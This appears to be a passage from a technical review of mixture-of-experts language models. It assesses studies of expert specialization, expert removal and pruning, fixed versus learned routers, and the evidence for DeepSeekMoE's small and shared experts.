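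Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, found some experts with a clear subject in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of three expert layers. That output is a weighted sum over the active experts, so each feature's activation splits exactly into the experts' contributions and a constant. In layer 30, 86.7% of the features to which one expert was a main contributor concerned Java programming, compared with 1.9% of features from other experts. The share of features on the expert's subject was 78.6% for an expert in front-end web code and 78.1% for one in geometry. A language model then labelled all 128 experts and grouped the labels, and 36 experts fell into groups that aren't subjects, such as punctuation and document structure.

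This partly conflicts with superposed specialization. Qwen3 has 128 experts per layer, compared with 32 in gpt-oss-20b and 64 in OLMoE, so each expert can have a narrower role. Lasy and colleagues also examined the features that lead to an expert being selected, while Zhuo and colleagues examined the features that experts produce. Zhuo and colleagues give these percentages for only four experts, and another expert in the same layer combined algorithms with exercise and health. The two accounts may describe different experts.

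Zhuo and colleagues' measurements, unlike routing counts, show that the active experts in layer 30 compute different things. If the eight active experts were identical, each would contribute to every feature in proportion to its routing weight, but the largest routing weight averaged 0.23 and the largest contribution averaged 0.51. Experts with different random weights would also compute different things, so the differences aren't necessarily useful. The results also don't show that only the Java expert can produce Java features, because other experts might produce them if the router sent them the same tokens.

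Specialization may also be easier to see across several layers than in one. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, recorded each token's top expert through nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b. Individual experts mixed unrelated concepts, but tokens with the same nine-layer path tended to have similar meanings, even across languages. One path grouped "overseas" with two Chinese words for the same idea. With 32 experts per layer, there are 32⁹, or about 35 trillion, possible paths. Tokens that share a path could hardly be very different, because they have been routed alike in nine consecutive layers.

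Because the router is linear, Ye and colleagues could split each token vector into a part that affects the router's scores and a part that can't. They clustered tokens on each part separately. Clusters based on the part that can't affect the scores were mostly repetitions of one token and averaged 1.1 distinct tokens in a sample of ten. Clusters based on the part that affects the scores averaged 4.3, and the different tokens in them tended to serve a similar function. This is consistent with the router responding more to meaning or function than to the word itself.

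### Telling a learned division from an arbitrary one

Testing a description of an expert on new text can reveal that it merely fits the examples, but it can't rule out an arbitrary division of features among experts. Even if each fine-grained feature had been assigned to an expert at random, a good description could still predict the expert's selections on new text, because the assignment never changes.

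Lasy et al. and Herbst et al. both tested prediction on unseen passages. Herbst et al. also had a language model write new sentences from the descriptions of 30 OLMoE experts. In most of these sentences, the described expert was among the eight that most promoted a target word. But OLMoE uses eight experts per token, so this mainly shows that the router selected the expert. On sentences written for other experts, the router left a given expert out about 80% of the time, which is no better than the 87.5% expected for an average expert on random tokens.

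Repeating training from a different random seed is a better test of whether the division reflects the text. If similar groupings recur, something in the data or the task probably favors them. The numbering of experts is arbitrary, so researchers first pair up the most similar experts from the two runs. *PRISM* (2026) does this for a vision model that learns from several existing vision models, called teachers. After matching, every seed produced the same pattern of which teachers use which groups of experts. That supports a real division in that system, but its teachers give the experts ready-made categories to divide up, and ordinary text does not provide such categories.

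None of the studies of feature specialization in language models repeated training in this way. The nearest evidence is in *MoE Pretraining* (Xin, 2026). Xin trained small language models from the same starting weights and changed only how processors shared the work, which alters rounding errors. The final loss hardly changed, but 92% of routing decisions changed in models using 4 of 16 experts per token, and practically all changed in models with 32 or 64 experts.

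This is only weak evidence that the division is arbitrary, because Xin counted a decision as changed if even one selected expert differed. The model with 64 experts selects 16 per token, so a decision in which 15 of the 16 stayed the same would count as changed. Xin also didn't match experts between runs, so two runs could contain the same groupings under different expert numbers. The largest model had only 117 million parameters. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) measures stability within a single run by comparing each token's top expert at successive checkpoints. This can't settle the matter either, because an arbitrary division could form early and then persist.

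Removing experts tests for functional specialization, and is worthwhile even if the division is arbitrary. If only one expert has trained on bruises and diodes, it might be the only one that handles them well. Removing it should then harm predictions about bruises and diodes and do little damage elsewhere. Lasy and colleagues didn't try this, and Zhuo and colleagues leave it as a hypothesis. Herbst and colleagues measured how much an expert's output promotes a word, but not whether other experts could compensate for its removal.

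Studies that do remove experts have had mixed results. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026), disabling the experts identified as important for a factual question made the model fail that question more often than disabling random experts did, but the model still answered correctly in many cases. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) fixed its predictions in advance and compared removing each group of experts with removing random groups of the same size. This comparison did not confirm most of the apparent specialties in its routing records.

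## What happens when experts are removed or the router is replaced

Routing records show which experts the router chose, but not whether other experts would have done just as well. Removing an expert tests this directly, because if the predictions stay the same, the model didn't need that expert for those tokens. The results of these tests seem to conflict, mostly because the tests differ in how much they changed and what they measured. OLMoE's loss barely rises when a token loses seven of its eight active experts in one early layer, but the model breaks down when half the experts are removed from every layer. Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, writes code almost as well with half its experts removed, while removing three particular experts out of 6,144 more than halves Qwen3-30B's score in grade-school maths.

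### Does load predict which experts matter?

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether usage statistics identify the experts a model depends on. They used four statistics: an expert's load, the average size of its output, its average routing weight when selected, and the standard deviation of its activations. For each one, the procedure was:

1. Pick a token position and rank the experts active there by the statistic.
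2. Replace the output of the highest-ranked expert with zero, and record how much the loss on the next token rises.
3. Restore that expert and do the same with the lowest-ranked one.
4. Repeat at 200 positions, and test whether removing the highest-ranked expert tends to do more harm.

The experiment covered five layers in each of three models (OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite), which gives 60 combinations of statistic and layer. None passed both significance tests after correction for the number of comparisons. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the average difference in harm divided by its standard deviation, and it was always below 0.23. For load, it ranged from −0.13 to 0.16 and averaged about 0.03, so load was close to useless for predicting which of a token's active experts mattered.

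As a control, Engmann and colleagues ranked the experts by the routing weight each received on the token in question. In OLMoE's last layer this gave a d of 0.231, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.37. They take this as proof that 200 positions are enough to detect a real effect. But the control was only slightly stronger than the best result they dismissed. It was significant in only one of its 15 model-layer combinations, and there one of the two tests gave a p-value of 0.019, above the corrected threshold of 0.01. The best of the 60 combinations had a d of 0.222, and they dismissed it because it failed that same test. The size of an expert's output also had a positive d in 14 of 15 cases, averaging 0.06. So there may be a weak relationship that this audit was too small to establish, though it would be little help in picking out experts for a single token.

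### Removing most of one layer

In another test on OLMoE, Engmann and colleagues removed a token's active experts cumulatively, starting with the one with the largest routing weight. The table shows the average rise in cross-entropy loss over 500 positions, in nats (the unit for loss computed with natural logarithms).

| Experts removed, of 8 | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
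| 1 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

The largest rise in loss at any tested layer from 0 to 9 was 0.083 nats, which raises perplexity by about 9%. At layer 15, the last one, loss rose by 0.431 nats, which raises perplexity by 54%. Engmann and colleagues conclude that the early layers are so redundant that almost any choice of experts to remove looks harmless.

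The loss rose much more at some positions than the averages suggest. At layer 15, the median rise was below 0.02 nats even with seven experts removed, but at one position in twenty it was at least 2.63 nats, which cuts the probability of the correct token to a fourteenth or less. At layer 9, the rise at one position in twenty was at least 0.71 nats, enough to halve the probability.

A small rise also doesn't show that the remaining expert took over the work of the other seven. An expert layer adds its output to the token's vector, which otherwise passes through unchanged along the residual path. Removing one expert shifted the layer's output by an average of 0.004 at layer 0 and 0.17 at layer 15. The early experts may be adding very little to most tokens, or later layers may be compensating for what is missing. In either case, the model could do without the early experts even if all eight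 computed different things.

### Removing experts from every layer

Each of those tests altered only one layer at one position. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*, disabled half the experts in every layer, choosing those with the lowest activation on general web text. The perplexity of an instruction-tuned OLMoE rose from 10.89 to at least 233. Its score on GSM8K, the grade-school maths test, fell from 36.2% to zero, and its MMLU score fell to chance.

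Removing experts in all 16 layers at once does more damage than the single-layer results would suggest. If 15 layers each added 0.083 nats to the loss and the last added 0.431, perplexity would rise about fivefold, but it rose at least 21-fold. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different versions of OLMoE and removed experts differently.

Which experts a token loses matters more than how many. When Cheng and colleagues kept all of OLMoE's experts but used only the top four per token instead of eight, perplexity rose only to 15.28. When they permanently disabled half the experts and let no others take their place, it rose to 799. If load is even, both changes leave a token with about four active experts on average, at their original weights. But permanent removal sometimes takes away the expert a token relies on most, which is much harder to make up for.

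Cheng and colleagues also replaced the missing experts with the next-ranked ones, which is close to a direct test of whether experts can replace one another. When weighted by the original router probabilities, the substitutes reduced OLMoE's perplexity from 799 to 352. They reduced DeepSeek-V2-Lite's only from 17.21 to 16.64, compared with a normal perplexity of 9.00. Neither model came close to its normal perplexity, so the substitutes could not do most of what the missing experts had done.

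Removal tests can also damage a model by rescaling the remaining experts' weights, regardless of what the removed experts had learned. OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite were trained with routing weights that add up to less than one. Suppose a token's active experts have a total weight of 0.4 and removal leaves 0.2. Rescaling the remaining weights to add up to one makes those experts' contribution five times as large as it was in training. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, rescaling raised perplexity from 17.21 to 258,622 with the same experts disabled. The Standing Committee study also rescaled the remaining weights in this model, so some of the harm it attributed to missing committees may have come from the rescaling.

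### Pruning half the experts

Engineers remove experts permanently, or prune them, to save memory. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, score each expert on a sample of text and remove those with the lowest scores, without retraining. The score is

$$S_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} g_j(x)\,\|E_j(x)\|$$

where $X_j$ is the set of tokens that expert j processes, $g_j$ is its routing weight and $\|E_j(x)\|$ is the size of its output. Because the average covers only the tokens the expert receives, a rarely used expert with a large effect keeps a high score. The table compares this method, REAP, with removing the experts that have the lowest load. In both cases half of the experts in every layer are gone.

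| Model | Test | Full model | REAP | Lowest load removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | Writing code | 0.636 | 0.619 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 0.540 | 0.522 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | Using tools | 0.690 | 0.674 | 0.197 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | Multiple choice | 0.750 | 0.692 | 0.506 |
| Kimi K2 | Writing code | 0.631 | 0.624 | 0.056 |
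| Kimi K2 | Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 0.554 | 0.576 | 0.000 |
| Kimi K2 | Using tools | 0.666 | 0.564 | 0.218 |
| Kimi K2 | Multiple choice | 0.780 | 0.643 | 0.439 |

The models keep almost all of their coding ability when the experts to remove are chosen well. Removing the same number of experts with the lowest load destroys that ability, so the models needed some of those experts to code. This also limits Engmann and colleagues' claim that pruning works because removing nearly any selection of experts is harmless.

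The claim holds for light pruning. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, compared five methods on models with up to 122 billion parameters. When they pruned 10% of the experts in Qwen3.5-35B, with code as the calibration text, the five methods' average benchmark scores were between 48.3 and 48.8, against 48.9 for the full model. At 50%, the scores ranged from 32.2 to 43.0. Pruning by load came last in 43 of 54 conditions. In one of the worst cases, they measured load on transcripts of AI agents repairing software, and removing the less-used half of the experts cut Qwen3.5-35B's GSM8K score from 92% to 2%. Their own method also removed half the experts, using the same transcripts, and the score stayed at 92%.

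That method, HOPE, also counts pairs. If $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the sizes of two experts' weighted outputs on a token, removing both can leave an error as large as

$$(a_i + a_j)^2 = a_i^2 + a_j^2 + 2a_i a_j$$

and a method that scores experts separately misses the last term. HOPE's advantage was largest at high pruning rates, reaching 6.1 percentage points over REAP on a hard software-repair test. The measure uses only the sizes of the outputs, however, so it can't tell whether two experts that often work together are duplicates or complement each other.

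### Redundant, or rarely needed?

If a model keeps its coding score after half its experts are removed, many of its experts may have been redundant, or the model may have lost knowledge that coding doesn't require. Average loss is a poor way to tell these apart. If removing an expert raises the loss by 3 nats on only one token in a thousand, the average rises by only 0.003 nats.

Changing the text used to choose which experts to prune is a better test of specialization. When Lasby and colleagues chose experts using general web text instead of code, coding accuracy collapsed, falling to zero for some models. The choice of text should matter much less if the pruned experts were merely spare copies. Tseng and colleagues compared the experts pruned using programming exercises with those pruned using software-repair transcripts. The two sets had an average overlap (Jaccard similarity) of about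 0.6, compared with more than 0.95 for repeated samples of the same kind of text. Both kinds of text concern programming, so the difference would probably be larger between, for example, programming and law.

The harm from removing experts also varies by task. In Qwen3-30B, removing half the experts with REAP reduced the coding score only from 0.558 to 0.541, but the average on multiple-choice tests fell from 0.721 to 0.503. Using general text to choose which experts to remove improved multiple-choice results only slightly. Questions on many subjects may draw on knowledge spread over many experts, each needed only occasionally, but a general weakening of the model could produce the same pattern.

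Merging is another test of redundancy, since two experts that compute the same function could share one set of weights at no cost. Lasby and colleagues treat the merged expert's output as a fixed mixture of the original two, with share α for expert i, and obtain the expected error

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(g_i+g_j)^2\,(r-\alpha)^2\,\|E_i(x)-E_j(x)\|^2\right], \qquad r = \frac{g_i}{g_i+g_j}$$

The error from merging disappears if the experts are identical, or if the router always mixes them in the same ratio. In practice, halving the number of experts in Qwen3-30B by merging them reduced its coding score to 0.364 with one method and 0.397 with another, far below the 0.541 it scored with REAP. The method that scored 0.364 also cut the creative-writing score from 0.811 to 0.008, but it beat REAP on multiple choice.

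This suggests, but doesn't prove, that most of the experts are not near-duplicates. Averaging weights can fail even for experts that compute the same function if their hidden units are in a different order. But one of the two methods reorders the units before averaging, and the experts' weights remained far apart even after the reordering.

### Three experts out of 6,144

A few experts are indispensable for reasons unrelated to subject matter. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, removed three experts from Qwen3-30B, one each in layers 1, 2 and 3. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 8.70 to 59.86, and the GSM8K score fell from 89.6% to 42.4%. Removing three random experts changed both by less than a point. In DeepSeek-R1, removing ten such indispensable experts reduced the score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics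 competition, from 79% to zero, although perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18.

These "super experts" occasionally produce extremely large outputs, which leave a few enormous entries in some tokens' vectors. Attention heads depend on those tokens as attention sinks, which receive attention that isn't needed elsewhere. Without the super experts, the sinks collapse and attention is disrupted throughout the model. Su and colleagues identified the same experts whether the input was web text, mathematics or code. Super experts do something that no other expert does, but removing them causes general harm, which is not evidence that the remaining experts have specialized.

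### Swapping experts on a single token

In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent tokens to different experts instead of removing experts. They took correct solutions that Qwen3-30B had written to hard maths problems. For each token, they sampled 32 alternative sets of eight experts at the model's last layer, choosing from the 32 experts with the highest router scores.

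The choice of experts hardly mattered for the 79% of tokens where the 32 alternative expert sets gave the actual next token an average probability above 90%. On these tokens, the router's set gave it a probability of 99.6%, and the best of the 33 sets gave it 99.8%. For the 7% of tokens where the alternatives averaged 50% or less, the router's set gave the actual next token 40.2% and the best set gave it 60.6%. The router's set was the best on only 0.8% of these tokens, while a set picked at random would be best on about 3%.

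Picking the best set after seeing the answer exaggerates what a better router could achieve. But the gap does show that the experts aren't interchangeable, because if all 32 computed the same thing, every set would give the same probability. On easy tokens, swapping experts can be harmless even when they differ, since the rest of the model already determines the prediction. Yoon and colleagues found similar gaps on difficult tokens in gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE. They point out that training evaluates only the experts that run, and that a balance loss doesn't measure how well the others would have predicted a token.

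### Routers that learn nothing

Mixture-of-experts models can outperform a dense model even when a fixed rule replaces the learned router. In a comparison that DeepSeek published in 2024, a dense model, with a single feed-forward block per layer, reached a loss of 2.060 on the Pile. Models with ten times as many parameters but the same number active per token reached 1.932 with hash routing, which assigns tokens by a fixed rule, and 1.881 with a learned top-1 router. Hash routing therefore achieved about 70% of the learned router's improvement over the dense model. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, it achieved only 40%. The dense model scored 4.9, the hash-routed model 6.5 and the model with the learned router 8.9, though scores this low can be very noisy.

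However, experts routed by a hash of the token's identity can still specialize, since each has its own vocabulary. A stricter control would give experts nothing consistent to learn from. *Self-Routing* includes one, a small model that picks two of eight experts at random each time a token passes through. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* uses a hash of the token's position, which doesn't depend on the word itself. Both also test frozen routers, which keep their random initial weights throughout training. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text. Its columns come from different studies and aren't comparable.

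| Routing | 8 experts per layer | 1,024 tiny experts per layer |
|---|---|---|
| None (dense model) | 33.6 | 34.5 |
| New random choice each time | 34.6 | – |
| Hash of position | – | 36.0 |
| Frozen random router | 27.0 | 35.0 |
| Learned linear router | 26.7 | 32.8 |

With a new random choice of experts each time, the eight experts did slightly worse than the dense model's single block, even though each token used two full-sized experts and so twice the feed-forward compute. The extra parameters didn't help when every expert saw the same random mixture of tokens. Part of the gap may come from the routing weights, which were also random and added noise to the predictions. Still, this is good evidence that the benefit of expert layers depends on dividing the input consistently.

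A frozen router still divides tokens consistently, since it tends to send similar vectors to the same experts. Earlier layers can also learn to produce vectors that its fixed weights divide usefully. *Self-Routing* removes the router's weights altogether and reads the experts' scores from designated entries of the token vector. After training, those entries separated tokens by expert more clearly than other entries did. So the division of tokens can be learned even when the router itself learns nothing, and the success of such a router is weak evidence that the division doesn't matter.

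The frozen and learned routers nearly tied in the eight-expert model, but the learned router might have had a clearer lead if it had been properly balanced. It had no balance loss and sent an average of 45% of tokens to its busiest expert. In a different small model, adding a balance loss reduced validation loss from 2.842 to 2.821 for the learned router, but only from 2.838 to 2.833 for Self-Routing.

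In *Equifinality*, hash and frozen routing both did worse than a dense model with the same compute per token, so they lost the entire benefit of having experts. The paper calls the drop in performance modest, which is true relative to its learned routers. Each result comes from a single run. The study's experts have only one hidden unit each. Such small experts may need more precise routing, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

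*Equifinality* also compared experts from two training runs with different random seeds. For each expert, it listed the 20 words the expert promoted most and found the most similar list among the 1,024 experts in the same layer of the other run. The average overlap was 0.13 to 0.15, or about five shared words. The paper's chance level of 0.0003 is the expected overlap for one random pair, but the best of 1,024 random matches would usually share one word, an overlap of about 0.03. Some expert roles therefore seem to recur between runs, but much less consistently than the paper's comparison implies.

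## The DeepSeekMoE case for small experts and shared experts

The design of a layer, as well as the way its load is balanced, may cause trained experts to overlap. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) made this argument and proposed two remedies that many later models use: many small experts, and shared experts that process every token.

Dai and colleagues identify two problems that balancing the load across experts does not fix. The first is what they call knowledge hybridity. Models at the time often had only 8 or 16 experts per layer and used one or two per token. With so few experts, each one receives tokens on many unrelated subjects and has to store unrelated knowledge in the same weights, where it is hard to use all at once. The second is knowledge redundancy. Tokens that go to different experts often need the same common knowledge, such as basic grammar, so several experts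 each learn it separately.

### Splitting experts into smaller ones

The remedy for hybridity is fine-grained segmentation, which starts from a layer with N experts, K of them active per token:

1. Divide each expert's hidden units into m equal groups, and make each group an expert of its own. The layer now has mN experts, each 1/m of the original size.
2. Let the router score all mN experts and select mK of them instead of K.

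With N = 16, K = 2 and m = 4, the layer goes from 16 experts with two active to 64 quarter-sized experts with eight active. Both versions hold the same number of expert weights and do the same amount of expert computation per token. Only the router grows, because it computes 64 scores instead of 16.

But the router has far more combinations of experts to choose from. There are 120 ways to choose 2 experts from 16, and 4,426,165,368 ways to choose 8 from 64. Dai and colleagues argue that this lets the model break knowledge into smaller pieces and combine them more precisely for each token.

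The large number is only an upper bound, because small experts that the router always selects together act as one large expert, like the fixed pairs described earlier. Very small experts also run inefficiently on the hardware, which is why Dai and colleagues stopped at quarter-sized experts in their 16-billion-parameter model.

### Setting experts aside for common knowledge

The remedy for redundancy is to reserve $K_s$ of the small experts as shared experts. To keep the cost fixed, the router selects $K_s$ fewer of the others:

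$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{K_s} E_i(x) + \sum_{i \in \text{top-}(mK-K_s)} p_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

The second sum and the softmax behind $p_i$ cover only the routed experts. The shared experts have no routing weight, so the layer always adds their outputs in full. The main test model has one shared expert and 63 routed experts, seven of which are active per token.

Every token trains the shared expert, so it should learn what is useful for almost all tokens. The routed experts add to its output, so training mainly pushes them to correct the errors that remain. Relearning what the shared expert already supplies would do little to reduce the loss, so a routed expert's weights can be used for something else.

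He, Yang and colleagues (2026) formalize this argument in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts*. They write the function to be learned as a common part plus a separate part for each region of the input. When a shared expert learns the common part, each routed expert has to learn only the regional part instead of the sum of the two. Routed experts alone can represent the same function, so any advantage of adding a shared expert comes from learning the function with less data.

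In their worked example, the common part is a straight line and the regional parts are periodic waves. The routed experts can only combine waves. With a shared expert to fit the line, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Without one, it shrinks no faster than 1/√n, because waves fit a slope badly. The advantage disappears if the routed experts can fit a line too.

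This condition matters for DeepSeekMoE because its shared and routed experts are networks of the same kind and size, so neither is obviously better suited to common knowledge. The shared expert gets far more data, since a routed expert in the test model receives only about one token in nine when load is even. That could still make a shared expert worthwhile, but He and colleagues' analysis assumes fixed routing and leaves out load balancing, so it can't establish how much a real model gains.

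Rajbhandari, Li and colleagues had already used a shared expert in *DeepSpeed-MoE* (2022). Their design sends each token through one fixed feed-forward block and one routed expert, which they thought of as correcting the fixed block's errors. They chose it for speed, because top-2 routing sends each token's data to two experts, often on other devices, while their design sends it to only one. In a model with 32 experts per layer, the validation loss was about the same as with top-2 routing, and training was more than 10% faster. Dai and colleagues credit them with the prototype, and present their own version as a way to reduce redundancy. By mid-2024, *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* described shared experts as a mainstream choice.

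### A deliberately weak balance loss

DeepSeekMoE keeps the usual balance loss, applied only to the routed experts, to protect against collapse. Its coefficient was 0.01 in the 2-billion-parameter test models, but Dai and colleagues lowered it to 0.001 for the 16-billion-parameter model. They had placed all the experts of a layer on the same device, so more even load would not have saved time, and they found that a larger coefficient made the model worse.

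Dai and colleagues spread each layer's routed experts over four devices in a 145-billion-parameter model, so balance mattered for speed again. They used a coefficient of 0.003 for the loss that balances individual experts and added a second loss, with a coefficient of 0.05, that evens out the load between devices. Suppose a device holds two experts, one with 1.6 times the average load and the other with 0.4 times. The device as a whole has an average load, so the second loss does not push the two experts' loads closer together.

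DeepSeekMoE uses two balancing penalties, a light one to keep every expert in training and a heavier one to keep the hardware busy. It relies on the architecture to make the experts differ.

### Better prediction at the same cost

The main baseline is GShard, an earlier design with 16 full-sized experts and top-2 routing. The comparison also includes the hash-routed model described in the previous section and a dense model with 16 full-sized blocks that all process every token. Dai and colleagues trained the models on 100 billion tokens, mostly English and Chinese, and measured cross-entropy loss on the Pile.

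| Model | Shared + routed experts | Active per token | Active expert parameters | Pile loss | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GShard | 0 + 16 | 0 + 2 | 0.24 billion | 1.867 | 10.2 |
| GShard, experts 1.2 times larger | 0 + 16 | 0 + 2 | 0.28 billion | 1.824 | 15.2 |
| GShard, experts 1.5 times larger | 0 + 16 | 0 + 2 | 0.35 billion | 1.808 | 15.7 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 1 + 63 | 1 + 7 | 0.24 billion | 1.808 | 16.6 |
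| Dense, 16 blocks | 16 + 0 | 16 + 0 | 1.89 billion | 1.806 | 16.5 |

At equal size and compute, DeepSeekMoE's loss is 0.059 lower than GShard's, which means about 6% lower perplexity. GShard matches DeepSeekMoE's loss when its experts are 1.5 times as large.

The second comparison is probably more reliable. Making GShard's experts 20% larger lowered the loss by 0.043, while enlarging them by a further 25% lowered it by only 0.016. This difference suggests that the basic GShard run may have had an unusually high loss. If so, the gap of 0.059 overstates DeepSeekMoE's advantage, but DeepSeekMoE would still have one because it matches the largest GShard with a third fewer expert parameters.

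DeepSeekMoE's advantage over GShard also held in larger models. After training on 245 billion tokens, the 145-billion-parameter DeepSeekMoE had a Pile loss of 1.876, against 1.961 for a GShard model that was about 6% smaller.

Dai and colleagues call the dense model a strict upper bound for mixture-of-experts models of the same total size, and conclude that DeepSeekMoE comes close to the best possible result. The near-tie is some evidence against heavy redundancy, because 64 experts full of duplicated knowledge should perform worse than a model that uses all its weights on every token. But the bound isn't strict, because a router can switch off parts of a layer for particular tokens, which the dense model can't do. The dense model may also waste some of its own weights, so matching it doesn't show that DeepSeekMoE has little waste left.

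### Which change helped?

DeepSeekMoE uses smaller experts than GShard and adds a shared expert. To separate the effects of these two changes, Dai and colleagues modified GShard in stages while keeping total and active parameters constant. They first turned one of its 16 experts into a shared expert, which improved most benchmark scores. They then split the experts in two (1 shared and 31 routed) and in four (1 shared and 63 routed), and overall performance improved each time.

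The first stage is essentially Rajbhandari and colleagues' design, which sends each token to one fixed expert and one routed expert. They had found that it performed about as well as top-2 routing, so the evidence that a shared expert improves quality was mixed even with full-sized experts.

The later stages make the experts smaller, but they also reduce the shared expert's share of the expert computation for each token. That share is half with full-sized experts, a quarter after the experts are split in two, and an eighth after they are split in four. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the shared expert doing less of the computation.

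Another experiment makes this unlikely. Dai and colleagues kept 64 small experts with eight active and varied how many were shared. The loss on the Pile was 1.808 with one shared expert, 1.806 with two and 1.811 with four. With four, half of the active experts are again shared, yet the loss is far below GShard's 1.867. The case for small experts is therefore fairly strong, at least at this scale.

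The case for shared experts is weaker because Dai and colleagues never trained a model with small experts and no shared expert. The obvious control would have had 64 small routed experts with eight active. The losses with one, two and four shared experts were nearly equal, which could mean that one is enough to hold the common knowledge or that shared experts make little difference once the routed experts are small. Dai and colleagues chose one shared expert for every three active routed experts, the ratio that gave the loss of 1.806, although a difference of 0.002 could easily be noise.

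### Disabling the preferred experts

Dai and colleagues also tested redundancy directly, because lower loss doesn't show that the experts overlap less. For each token, they disabled a fraction of the routed experts, starting with those the router scored highest, and let the router select the usual number from the rest. They compared DeepSeekMoE with the GShard model with 1.5 times larger experts, because the two have the same loss when no experts are disabled. DeepSeekMoE's loss rose more. They concluded that its routed experts are harder to replace and so less redundant.

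The result fits that conclusion. It is more impressive because DeepSeekMoE's shared expert stayed on throughout the test, which should have reduced the damage.

But the models differ in more than redundancy. GShard's experts are six times as large as DeepSeekMoE's, and there are 16 of them instead of 63. Disabling a sixteenth of the routed experts removes one of GShard's two choices for a token and about four of DeepSeekMoE's seven. GShard's substitute is a large expert trained on a broad mixture of text, so it may process almost any token tolerably well. That would make GShard's experts easier to replace, as Dai and colleagues say, but the reason may be their breadth (the hybridity problem) more than duplicated knowledge. A fairer test of the shared expert's effect on redundancy would compare two models with experts of the same size and number, only one of which has a shared expert.

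Routing weights could also distort the result. Suppose all the routed experts were identical, and the router gave a token's top seven a combined weight of 0.7 and the next seven a combined weight of 0.1. If the next seven keep those weights when the top seven are disabled, the routed output shrinks to a seventh of its normal size. The loss would probably rise, even though the experts are identical. Dai and colleagues don't specify whether they recalculated the weights. If they didn't, a model whose router concentrates more weight on the top experts would look less redundant, whatever its experts had learned.

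Dai and colleagues also ran the opposite test, reducing the number of active routed experts so that the lowest-ranked ones dropped out. With four active instead of seven, DeepSeekMoE's loss was comparable to that of the basic GShard model. They take this as a sign that the model retrieves relevant knowledge more accurately. *MoE Lens* found that perplexity in the released 16-billion-parameter model rose by only about 5% when each token used one routed expert, the highest-weighted, instead of six.

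So removing the top experts does a lot of harm, but removing the lower-ranked ones does little. These findings complicate the claim of low redundancy. Both would be expected if the router gave most of the weight to one or two experts per token and the others added little. As with pruning, the lower-ranked experts might be redundant or just rarely needed.

Training with fewer active experts from the start is a cleaner test of efficiency because it doesn't remove anything from a finished model. Dai and colleagues trained a version with one shared and three routed experts active, which outperformed GShard with half the active expert parameters. A version of the 145-billion-parameter model with half as many active experts reached a Pile loss of 1.888, only 0.012 worse than the full version. These models use their active parameters well, but the reason could be a wider choice of experts as much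 as less overlap between them.

### Replacing the shared expert

Disabling the shared expert and activating an eighth routed expert in its place kept the amount of computation the same but raised the Pile loss from 1.808 to 2.414, an increase in perplexity from about 6.1 to 11.2. Dai and colleagues conclude that the routed experts can't replace the shared expert because it holds fundamental knowledge that they lack.

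The eighth routed expert couldn't have fully replaced the shared expert, even if it had been an exact copy. The shared expert's output counts in full, while a routed expert's output is multiplied by its softmax probability. These probabilities add up to one, so the eighth-highest can't be more than 1/8, and the copy would have restored at most an eighth of the missing output. Much of the damage could therefore have occurred even if the two experts had the same knowledge.

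The model had also used the shared expert for every token throughout training. Later layers learned to work with vectors that include its output, and the routed experts learned to add to it. Removing a component like this can severely damage a model whatever the component contains, as with the few "super experts" whose removal disrupts attention throughout a model. The rise in loss shows that this trained model depends on its shared expert, but a model trained without one could have stored the same knowledge elsewhere and might have predicted text just as well.

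In *On DeepSeekMoE*, Nguyen, Doan and colleagues (2025) trained models with and without shared experts. Each model had 66 small experts, eight of them active per token. Making two of the experts shared lowered perplexity slightly in a model with 158 million parameters (from 13.63 to 13.49) but not in one with 679 million (9.51 without shared experts, 9.52 with them). In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li and colleagues likewise found that shared experts matter little compared with the number and size of the experts.

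## Later tests of small and shared experts

DeepSeekMoE splits experts into smaller ones, which changes their number and size together. Dai and colleagues also never tested small experts without a shared one. Studies from 2026 vary these choices separately. They support using many fairly small experts, but the evidence for shared experts remains mixed.

### How many experts, and how small

For *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues trained models with 10 million to 300 million active parameters and up to 6.6 billion in total. They describe a layer by its number of experts, n, and by the granularity g, which is an expert's hidden width divided by that of the dense block it replaces. To keep the active parameters equal, they set

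$$k = \frac{1}{g}, \qquad s = n\,g$$

where k is the number of active experts and s is the ratio of total to active expert parameters. With g = 1/4 and n = 16, four experts are active and s is 4. Splitting every expert in two gives g = 1/8 and n = 32, and s stays at 4. Doubling n alone raises s to 8, which takes more memory but almost no extra computation.

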